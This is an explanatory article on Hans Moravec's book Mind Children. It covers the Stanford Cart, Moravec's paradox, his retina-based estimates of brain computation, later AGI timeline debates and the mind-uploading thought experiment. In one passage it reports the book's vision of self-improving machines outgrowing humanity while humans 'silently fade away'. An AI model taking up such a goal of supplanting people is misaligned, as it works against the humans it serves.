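# Hans Moravec's Mind Children (1988): its forecast of human-level machines, mind uploading and robot successors

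## The book, and why crossing a room is harder for a machine than chess

*Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence* (1988) is a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, about what happens once machines become as intelligent as people. Harvard University Press published it that October, and German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and Italian editions followed. The title is Moravec's name for intelligent machines, which he regards as humanity's offspring by culture and design, though not by genes.

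Moravec came to the subject by building robots. He spent most of the 1970s at Stanford University, trying to get one to cross a room. His supervisor there was John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In June 1980, McCarthy wrote a letter recommending his former student to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 1980). Moravec went on to direct the Mobile Robot Laboratory there. The biographical page *Hans P. Moravec* says that in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid to sell robots that find their own way around. The book grew out of an article for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls the article with some embarrassment because it called for spending billions of dollars on hardware for what might be a single humanlike machine.

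The book's argument starts from the falling price of computing. Moravec expects a personal computer to match the human brain in about forty years. By then, he predicts, robots improved step by step from simple beginnings will be able to do whatever people do. People who do not want to be left behind may have their minds moved into computers. Machines that design their own successors will eventually outgrow both biology and humanity, leading to a world Moravec calls "postbiological", in which self-improving machines take the lead from living organisms. The book opens with robots and the trouble they have in seeing and moving, then turns to the history and future of computing power. The middle chapters cover ways of joining people to machines, such as robot bodies that a person operates from a distance, and the transfer of minds. Later chapters discuss computer viruses, artificial life and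 simulated worlds.

### How readers received it

McCarthy also refereed the manuscript. In his report to the publisher, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication because the book "will stretch many people's imaginations". He found the computer history dull and the later chapters better than the earlier ones, and he asked Moravec to expand a chapter then called "What am I?". He also objected that many of the ideas for building nanocomputers (computers with molecule-sized parts) involved "wishful thinking", and that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge this. He applied this complaint to little else in the report, but in his rough notes in the same file he asked for more frankness about wishful thinking in general, although he also called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

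The press reviewers mostly enjoyed the book but distrusted parts of it. The science reporter M. Mitchell Waldrop (1989), in the *New York Times* review *The Souls of the New Machines*, thought the robotics chapters alone made the book worth reading, but wanted more argument for the assumption that advanced machines will be conscious, and more about jobs, human dignity and war. Leithauser (1989), in the *New Yorker* review *No Loyalty to DNA*, called it "a tonic book" but noticed a small sleight of hand, in which Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as labels for two kinds of software message, then drops the quotation marks and writes as though the robot felt both. Perrin (1988), in the *Washington Post* review *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, guessed that it was the most lurid book Harvard had ever published. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum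 were much harsher.

An early review in Kirkus Reviews (1988) got the book's ending wrong, telling booksellers and librarians that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec "opts for symbiosis". The book does contain a good deal of symbiosis, but Moravec treats it as a temporary stage. In a passage that Perrin quotes, humans benefit for a time from the robots' labour and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Leithauser quotes another passage, in which human DNA "will find itself out of a job" after losing an evolutionary race.

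### Five hours to cross a room

Moravec made these forecasts knowing how badly robots worked. His doctoral project was the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera that a large computer controlled remotely. In a mid-1990s interview with Platt in *Superhumanism*, Moravec recalled that by 1979 the cart reached its goal three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet.

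Most of those hours went on computing. From the description of a typical run by Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, and from his later accounts, the procedure went like this:

1. The cart stood facing a wall of painted spots. The program compared where the spots appeared in the camera's picture with where an ideal camera would have shown them, and calculated a polynomial to correct the distortion.
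2. An operator drove the cart to the obstacle course and typed in a destination, say 50 metres forward and 20 to the right. The camera then slid along a 50-centimetre track and took nine pictures.
3. One routine picked out about 30 distinctive patches in one of the pictures, typically the corners of objects. Another routine searched for the same patches in the remaining eight.
4. The program worked out how far away each patch was. Near things shift more than distant things when a camera moves sideways. If the camera moves a distance *b*, its focal length is *f* and a patch shifts by *d* in the picture, the patch lies at a distance of *fb/d*. For a faraway patch *d* is tiny, so a small matching error produces a large error in distance. Nine pictures can be paired in 36 ways, which allows many estimates for each patch, and the program used statistics to deal with false matches.
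5. The result was a sparse three-dimensional map of a few dozen points. The program planned a path around them, turned the path into commands for the motors and wheels, and moved the cart about a metre.
6. It then took new pictures, found the old points again, worked out from them where the cart now stood, and revised the map and the route.

The cart took about ten minutes to travel each metre, using a computer that did a million calculations a second, according to the caption *Stanford Cart in 1979* on Moravec's website. That is some 600 million calculations per metre. Even so, the maps were "barely adequate", and the program blundered every few tens of metres. According to the abstract of Moravec's thesis, the cart covered indoor courses of 20 metres, slightly less than the distance given in the interview, in about five hours, with three or four swerves around obstacles. Outdoors, it passed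 two obstacles and hit the third. Harsh light had spoiled the pictures, and the cart moved so slowly that the shadows shifted during the run.

A chess program has none of these problems, because someone types in each move and the program keeps a record of which piece is on which square. The cart's program had to work out its equivalent of the board position from grey patches in a picture, and everything it did next depended on getting that right. It had no way to detect its mistakes. Moravec told Platt that chance combinations of bad readings would lead the robot to a false conclusion "while being sure that it was right".

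In the early 1980s Moravec's group made its camera-based method about ten times faster and ten times more accurate, but it remained just as prone to sudden failure. In 1984 Moravec replaced the cameras with ten-dollar ultrasonic range finders and had the program map the surrounding space instead of individual objects. To his surprise, that robot navigated reliably. So at least part of the difficulty lay in the method, and a faster computer would not have removed it.

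### The paradox and its explanation

On page 15 of the book, Moravec generalises from this experience. He writes that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had noticed it too, writing in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, applied the idea in the same decade by setting out to build robots that sensed and acted with no reasoning component.

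Researchers had run into the problem in the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford first attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that the reasoning programs of the day did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but nobody could yet build a robot that reliably found and moved ordinary chess pieces.

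Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it. The book calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a phrase Leithauser quotes, and says it rests on much older, mostly unconscious knowledge. People overlook how hard seeing is because everyone can do it.

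Moravec also put rough numbers on the contrast. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. William Shanks spent years in the nineteenth century calculating pi to 707 places by hand and went wrong after the 527th, whereas a computer in 1989 passed a billion places in a few months. Moravec judged people and computers about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and computers a million times weaker at perception, movement and common sense. He counted common sense among the hard problems because the programs he knew had none. A medical program, for example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

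### The plan for building minds from the bottom up

Moravec thought that if evolution began with small nervous systems that could sense and move, engineers could start the same way, and that small computers would be enough for the first steps. An article adapted from the book and published in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) sets out the stages.

Moravec expected a general-purpose robot to come first, which owners could load with programs for different jobs, as they would a personal computer. He based its design on parts and software that already existed in laboratories: a Hitachi base with five wheels on telescoping legs for climbing stairs, a three-fingered hand by the engineer Ken Salisbury, his own mapping software, and a program from SRI International that picked out a known object in a jumble. The programs took a good part of an hour to recognise an object or plan a grasp, so the robot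 would need a computer about a thousand times faster. Moravec thought that would be possible by 2000 with some specialised circuits. He imagined former cleaners selling a program for cleaning bathrooms, and a Paris chef helping to write one for gourmet meals.

The next robots would learn from messages generated by their software. They would receive a success message when, for example, the batteries were full, and a trouble message when a collision was near. A second program would record the circumstances that preceded each message and issue a weaker message when similar circumstances arose again, so the robot would gradually learn to avoid the steps that led to trouble. Moravec warned that if these secondary messages did not fade fast enough along the chain of steps, the robot would develop something like a phobia or an addiction. In a passage of the book reproduced on biblio-excerptise's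 *Mind Children* page, a robot finds a door closed and says "knock knock" for ever. Moravec's remedy is a module that sends a weak pain signal at each repetition, so that the robot "will have acquired the ability to become bored". Commenting on the passage in 1995, Amol Mali pointed out that this would ruin a robot whose job was to knock until a sleeper woke up.

Learning from accidents is slow and dangerous, since a robot that learns about roads by wandering onto them will soon be destroyed. Moravec therefore wanted a world simulator, a program that could model a room and everything likely to happen in it, including what was probably on the kitchen counters and what would happen if the robot turned a tap. The robot could then learn about stairs by falling down simulated ones. Moravec expected the simulator by about 2020. Reasoning would come last. He supposed that by 2030 roboticists could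 buy it ready-made from the conventional AI industry and connect it to the simulator.

The dates did not hold for long.

| Stage | Moravec, 1989 | Moravec, 1991 | Platt's interview, mid-1990s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose robot | 2000 | 2000–2010 | about 2010 |
| Robot that learns | no date | 2010–2020 | 2020 |
| World simulator | 2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030 |
| Reasoning on a human level | 2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040 |

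The general-purpose robot has not arrived by any of the dates in its row. The book's forecast was even bolder. An anonymous reader's review collected under *Mind children* cites page 23 as predicting "a general-purpose robot usable in the home" within ten years. Robot vacuum cleaners did reach homes in the early 2000s, but each did only one job. In October 2003, Moravec (2003) observed in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that computers would still not clean the floors or take out the garbage.

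Slow computers cannot explain why the first universal robots missed Moravec's forecast, because the computing power he had asked for arrived almost on time. In 1991 he had estimated that these robots would need a billion operations a second. According to the caption to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, an ordinary PC of 2002 was a thousand times as powerful as the cart's computer, which works out to the same billion. More power did help. Moravec reports in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that robots began to manage tasks such as fast long-distance driving once their computers became a hundred times more powerful during the 1990s.

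Parts of Moravec's simulator now exist. Engineers routinely train robot controllers in simulated surroundings before trying them in real ones, much as he proposed. Language models have learned from text much of the everyday knowledge he wanted to build in by hand, such as what a kitchen cupboard is likely to hold. No robot yet combines this training and knowledge well enough to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and cook.

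As Moravec predicted, reasoning came early and roboticists can buy it from AI companies, but he was wrong about the kind of AI that would supply it. The systems are neural networks. In 1989 Moravec thought these were best suited to simple learning of the sort that slugs do, and two years later he listed them among the well-publicised fads of the decade.

### The paradox in 2026

At first sight, the paradox looks stronger than ever. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but no robot on sale can be trusted to tidy a living room. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, surveyed the field in September and found that almost all the visible progress in AI was in work done inside a computer. The public can't try a robot counterpart to ChatGPT because there isn't one. People see demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred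 attempts, and contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, where Newman saw impressive feats and "a lot of spectacular failures". His list of things a general-purpose robot worker must master includes making sense of a cluttered scene, folding a shirt and changing plans when a child runs into the kitchen.

Moravec's explanation may not have held up as well. If older skills were harder to engineer, sight should be harder than the skilled use of hands, which is far more recent. Yet Newman credits computer vision with "incredible strides", though it still fails on crowded scenes, and calls today's robot hands "a pale imitation" of human ones. Common sense also fits the explanation poorly. Moravec classed it with perception, but language models have made great progress on it without a body.

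Training data accounts for this order better. Language models learned from the web and a large share of all the books ever written. Mathematics is written down, and people have put billions of photographs online. Hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels and does while it folds a shirt, so robot makers have to collect such data themselves, slowly, with real machines. But training data doesn't explain why chess was already easier for machines than crossing a room in the 1970s, when neither the chess programs nor the cart learned from large stores of data. For that period, Moravec's account that perception takes far more computation than chess seems closer to the truth.

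A third explanation is that bodies are hard to build. A human hand has about two dozen independent ways of moving and some 17,000 touch sensors. According to Newman, some robot hands now have as many as 27 such movements, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but nobody has made the sensors tough enough for heavy use or matched the hand's combination of strength, sensitivity and reliability. More data will not make the sensors last longer. This explanation has little to do with the cart, though, because its wheels were adequate and its problem was vision.

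Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is a regularity here to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he calls the paradox a statement about "what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on", with no power to predict which problems will be hard. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, and many are hard for both, but researchers have little reason to write about those. The examples that remain are striking mismatches, such as chess and walking, and a list made up of mismatches will look like a law. No one has run a fair test, which would draw tasks at random, rate how hard each is for people, and check whether the easy ones are harder for machines. Moravec's examples therefore show that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, which is a weaker claim than that tasks easier for people are harder for machines. The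 weaker claim can't support a timetable, and Moravec had used the stronger one to decide which abilities would take machines longest.

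## The retina calculation and the forecast of human-level machines

Moravec had another argument about timing, which does not depend on the paradox. He asked how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain, and how long the industry would take to make such a computer cheap. He called the goal "human equivalence", which ought to mean matching a person's overall mental ability. But he also used the phrase for a computer that merely has the necessary speed, and readers still argue about which of the two he was forecasting.

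Moravec started from the retina because biologists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system, and because programmers had written software that does similar work. The retina is a sheet of nerve cells half a millimetre thick at the back of the eye. About 100 million photocells detect light. Other cells average the signals over larger and smaller patches and compare them with those from a moment earlier, which picks out spots, lines and movement. The results leave through a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre sends a result for its own patch about ten times a second.

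Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to get one such result from a television picture. In the 1989 article adapted from the book, Moravec multiplies the three numbers:

1 million outputs × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec's estimate for the retina, one billion instructions per second, was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. He needed a scaling factor to extend this estimate to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give one trillion instructions per second. But it has 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are small, and that would give 100 trillion. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and arrived at ten trillion.

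The calculation estimates the computing power needed to reproduce neurons' results, however the neurons produce them. That is sensible for the retina, because programs that did the same work already existed. For the rest of the brain, Moravec had to assume that it does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does, and that programmers would find equally efficient programs for it. He also had to assume that thinking is computation, which Penrose denies. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned the scaling in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointing out that the retina is highly optimised and has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more. Sandberg's own rough estimate, based on the signals passing between columns of cortical cells, was a thousand times the book's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical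 and said he would use another structure if anyone had a convincing computer equivalent for it, but nobody did.

### The falling price of computing

Moravec then plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900, counting the operator's wages for the early mechanical calculators. The cost of a given amount of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, or by half about every two years. A typical desk computer of the late 1980s was a million times too slow to match a brain, so at that rate desk computers would catch up in forty years. The Cray 2 was ten thousand times too slow, a gap that would take nearly 27 years to close at the same rate, although Moravec wrote "a little over twenty".

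Moravec predicted that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quotes these dates from the book in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

Because the trend is steep, even a large error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would move these dates by relatively few years. Using neuron count alone or volume alone would change the estimate by a factor of ten and the dates by less than seven years. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, quotes page 60 of the book, where Moravec says that even a thousandfold error would shift the arrival of fully intelligent machines by "a mere 20 years".

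Moravec's forecast of the hardware was good, and the supercomputer came early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, each with two processors, for about six million dollars. *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives their measured speed as over ten trillion operations a second, and several more expensive machines had already passed that mark. The forecast for the personal computer is harder to check because it depends on what counts as one. The ordinary PC of 2002 performed a billion operations a second, and at the old rate of improvement its successors would reach ten trillion around 2029. Graphics cards for video games reached that speed in the late 2010s for less than $1,000, though only at their peak and on work that splits into many parallel pieces.

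### Twenty-five years of estimates

Moravec had been making such estimates since the early 1970s, and had forecast much earlier dates for human-level machines. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave two arguments that the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, was about a million times too slow. First, he estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole picture of a million points. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Second, he calculated that if the brain's 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, it handles 40 trillion bits a second, which he put at about a million times the computer's maximum. He expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power within ten years.

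| Date of estimate | Basis | Operations per second | When the hardware would arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1976 | Vision, and a count of neurons | A million times a PDP-10 | In about ten years, for a million dollars |
| 1988 | Retina, compromise factor | 10 trillion | Supercomputer before 2010, $1,000 PC by 2030 |
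| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 trillion | $1,000 machine in the 2020s |

In 2004 Moravec recalled that the early plan was to wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for this, but he thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce the machine in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he based the book's forecast on the price of ordinary computers. He misremembers two details of the book. He recalls scaling the retina by neuron count to reach ten trillion, but that method would have given only one trillion, and he recalls a $10,000 computer where the book has $1,000.

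Moravec made his last revision in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He now considered volume the better guide, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. This raised the computing requirement tenfold, but the forecast date hardly moved because computers had begun to improve faster, with performance doubling every year by the late 1990s.

Moravec also checked his new brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at three trillion instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so a three-hundredth, which would fit a brain figure ten times higher,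 would also have sounded plausible.

### Was hardware really the bottleneck?

John McCarthy, Moravec's supervisor, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked the theory. Muehlhauser (2016), which traces old AI forecasts to their original sources, quotes McCarthy in 1977 asking for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. McCarthy guessed that it would take "five to 500 years".

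Moravec's case against this came from his daily work. Each picture from the cart's camera took several minutes to process, so he often had to run the program for hours before he could judge a change. He couldn't try ideas that would almost certainly have helped but would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower. More computing power would therefore lead to better theory, because researchers could test more of it. He compared AI with flight, where builders struggled until they had powerful engines and refined their wings afterwards. In 1976 he attributed his colleagues' neglect of the problem partly to "wishful thinking". McCarthy made the same charge against Moravec's nanocomputers a decade later.

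In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. Hanson wrote that if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the most powerful machine any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how powerful that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson added that many researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, which faster processors would not supply.

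Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and offered a model. It assumes that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer (MIPS are millions of instructions per second), that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. The researchers would then have enough power in year 20. If all but ten were dismissed and each of the ten got a $10 million machine, they would have enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". If the number of people matters that much, the date when computers become fast enough is only the earliest date at which researchers could succeed. Hanson answered that the model still lacked the number of trials needed and the cost of each, and Moravec had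 no figures for either.

Chess offers some evidence on how much progress comes from hardware and how much from theory. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano describes experiments by Hippke comparing old and new chess programs. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. New algorithms matter much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer. These results support both Moravec's view that progress came mostly from hardware up to a point and McCarthy's view that some levels can't be reached without new ideas.

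### From running a brain to training a model

Later forecasters used Moravec's method with different numbers. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's revised 100 trillion operations a second as a lower bound. For an upper bound he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, or roughly 100,000 trillion. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and AI researchers to get access up to ten years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 20,000 trillion and, as Yudkowsky recounts, expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

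The most thorough estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, one of which scales up from the retina as Moravec had. He concluded that 1,000 trillion operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, which is a hundred times the figure in *Mind Children*.

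All these numbers describe the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. Moravec had expected people to write much of the software, but the systems that succeeded are neural networks, which developers have to train. They run the network on an example, measure its error, adjust its connections slightly and repeat this an enormous number of times. The total computation is the amount needed for one run multiplied by the number of runs, and it can be vastly more than the finished network uses in a second.

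Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, a brain working at Carlsmith's rate would perform about 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) while growing into an educated adult. OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A computer running at the ten trillion operations a second in Moravec's book would have needed more than 300 years to do the same training. Moravec had partly recognized this need for computing power by 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot.

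Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used quantities from biology, which she called biological anchors, to estimate how much computing it would take to train human-level AI. The anchors in her 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, included a human lifetime of learning, brain-sized networks trained on tasks of various lengths, and all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. She weighted the anchors, estimated how quickly computing would grow and algorithms improve, and got a median date in the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own forecast to 2040.

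In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong with the forecast. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But, relying mainly on a single study of image recognition, she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Altogether, the effective computing available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, so a ten-billionfold increase would take less than ten years rather than 18. When John Crox put the corrected figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Nobody had those figures in 2020, so the result supports the model's design more than its record as a forecast.

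### Did Moravec predict 2010 or 2028?

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened his essay against Cotra's report with Moravec. The essay is partly an invented dialogue, in which a character called Moravec says that the book projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". Christiano objected in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He read the book as predicting transformative AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins.

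Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, then passed on someone else's comment about the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 of the book. The commenter took it to mean intelligent machines by 2028, not just the hardware for them. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and disagreed with that reading. He thought Moravec was forecasting human-level computing power in a personal computer in forty years, and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty, by 2038.

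The 2010 reading is wrong because it treats Moravec's date for the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer as his date for AI. He didn't expect anyone to use such a machine for AI. In 1998 he explained why, asking why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Yudkowsky suggested in reply that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998, after watching ten years pass. But by Moravec's account, he had given up on an AI supercomputer before he wrote the book.

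Choosing between 2028 and 2038 is harder because Moravec did not clearly separate his forecast for the hardware from his forecast for the working machine. The sentence Finnveden quotes treats an error in the hardware estimate as an error in the arrival date of "fully intelligent machines". Yet the 1989 article follows the hardware discussion with the question "what about the software?" and predicts that reasoning programs will be ready for robots by 2030, but that combining the programs and robots properly will take many more years. The fairest summary is that he expected cheap hardware by about 2028 and humanlike machines then or in the following decade.

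### Can a brain give a date at all?

Yudkowsky's main objection holds despite his misreading. He notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. Moravec graphed only how much computing is available, but the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge.

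A human-level machine could well need less computing power than the brain has. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can do at most about a hundred steps in sequence in a moment, though billions of cells work in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible, so some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation may take a chip much less.

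The comparison with watts is a little unfair to the retina calculation. Moravec counted the instructions in programs that did the retina's job, which is the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky says is missing. But he could do this for only one ten-thousandth of his total for the brain, and he extrapolated the rest. Estimates of the brain's computing power run from Moravec's ten trillion operations a second to Bostrom's later figure of 100,000 trillion, a difference equivalent to 27 years of progress on Moravec's own trend for the cost of computing.

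Defenders of the method reply that a forecast should be judged against its rivals. Christiano thinks forecasts from biological anchors have done relatively well, and Carl Shulman, another commenter, argues that computing deserves the most weight because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Alexander finds that AI progress since 2020 has followed computing quite closely, without the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought might upset the calculation, though Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's 2050s. The progress since 2020 is good evidence that more computing brings better AI, but it does not show how much computing human-level AI needs, which the argument estimated from the brain.

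Even so, 2028 has become an ordinary forecast. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported a provisional estimate by Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, so by late 2029 at the latest. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Moravec also wanted a robot with senses and movements comparable to a person's, so a system could meet Hassabis's standard and still fall short of the book's.

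The dates also agree for a reason that Moravec did not foresee. He thought AI would have to wait until a machine as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000. Instead, companies filled data centres with chips and used far more computing to train a single model than he had calculated a mind would need.

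## The robot surgeon, personal identity and simulated worlds

Moravec's idea of moving a person's mind into a computer dated from his schooldays. He told Platt that when another student insisted no machine could be truly human, he asked what would happen if someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and at what point the humanness would disappear. Around 1976 he sent a student at Caltech an article on transferring a living brain into a computer in this way. In 2003 the student, who signs as ^z, recalled it in *MindChildren* as "heady bedtime reading". The novelist and mathematician Rudy Rucker described such a transfer in his 1982 novel *Software*, but according to *Answering Machines*, roboticists call it "The Moravec Transfer".

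### The operation

In the scene that Moravec adapted from the book, you lie awake with your skull numbed, next to a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens your skull and rests a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on your brain. Each later step works only if a further assumption is true.

| What happens | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| The hand maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres of brain and picks up the pulses passing between neurons. | Instruments can record everything that matters in living tissue without disturbing it. |
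| The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, gives it the same inputs as the tissue, and adjusts it until the outputs nearly match. | A computer can calculate whatever the neurons do, and the surgeon understands brains well enough to write the program. |
| You press a button. While you hold it down, electrodes override the neurons and send the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain. | The layer affects the rest of the brain only through signals that electrodes can imitate. |
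| If you notice no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue. | You would notice if something important were missing. |
| The hand sinks a little deeper and the process starts again, until the skull is empty. | Small errors do not add up from layer to layer. |
| The surgeon lifts out the hand, your old body dies, and you open your eyes in a new one. | The simulation is conscious, and it is you. |

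In an earlier version, *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec 1986), the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, and tiny relays around each clump switch between the tissue and its simulation. If the brain has the 40 billion neurons Moravec assumed in 1976, it has 400 million such clumps. Replacing one clump a second would take almost 13 years, which is slower than replacing whole layers.

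Pressing the button would expose some faults. If the program for a patch of visual cortex were wrong, you might see a hole in the scene that disappeared when you let go. Faults that take longer to appear would be harder to catch, because a simulation that couldn't form lasting memories might easily pass a test of a few seconds. The button also can't show whether the simulated layer contributes any experience. You say "no difference" because the rest of your brain sends certain signals to your mouth. If the simulation gives the rest of your brain the same inputs as the tissue did, you will say the same words whatever has happened to your experience. The surgeon has already checked on a screen that the signals match, so your report adds almost no evidence about whether your experience has changed.

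### Would the patient fade away?

Roger Penrose, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, called the operation one of its "more horrific passages". He thought a volunteer might well not notice when a small part of the brain stopped working. But as the surgeon removed more of the brain, Penrose thought, less of the mind would be left to notice anything, and awareness would disappear, however well the computer performed afterwards.

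The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known reply to this kind of worry in 1995. He argued that if experience faded during such a replacement, a patient halfway through would have only faint experiences yet sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever. The patient would be thinking clearly but be completely wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is damaged too, whereas the simulation is assumed to keep reasoning intact. Chalmers concluded that the experience probably does not fade. His argument makes Penrose's story less plausible, but neither it nor any test on the patient could rule the story out.

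Penrose's larger complaint was that Moravec took it for granted that thinking is computation and that any computer running the right program would be conscious. The book did not discuss the philosopher John Searle, who had been attacking that assumption for years. Searle imagines a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules for handling Chinese characters so well that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. The person understands none of the conversation, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that brains cause consciousness and that anything else that caused it would need the relevant causal powers. He did not claim that only neurons could be conscious. If Searle is right, the operation kills the patient and leaves a machine that acts as if the patient had survived.

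Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, answered that Searle was wrong to look for understanding in a person working through a program by hand. The understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on paper, and the person would be a cog. Producing one second of intelligent conversation this way would take perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes. Moravec also argued that a system able to attribute thoughts and feelings to others, as people do, can attribute them to itself. He thought this self-attribution gave a mind its inner life, whether in a brain or a computer. This explains why a robot would say it was conscious, but Searle could accept the explanation and still ask whether the robot was right.

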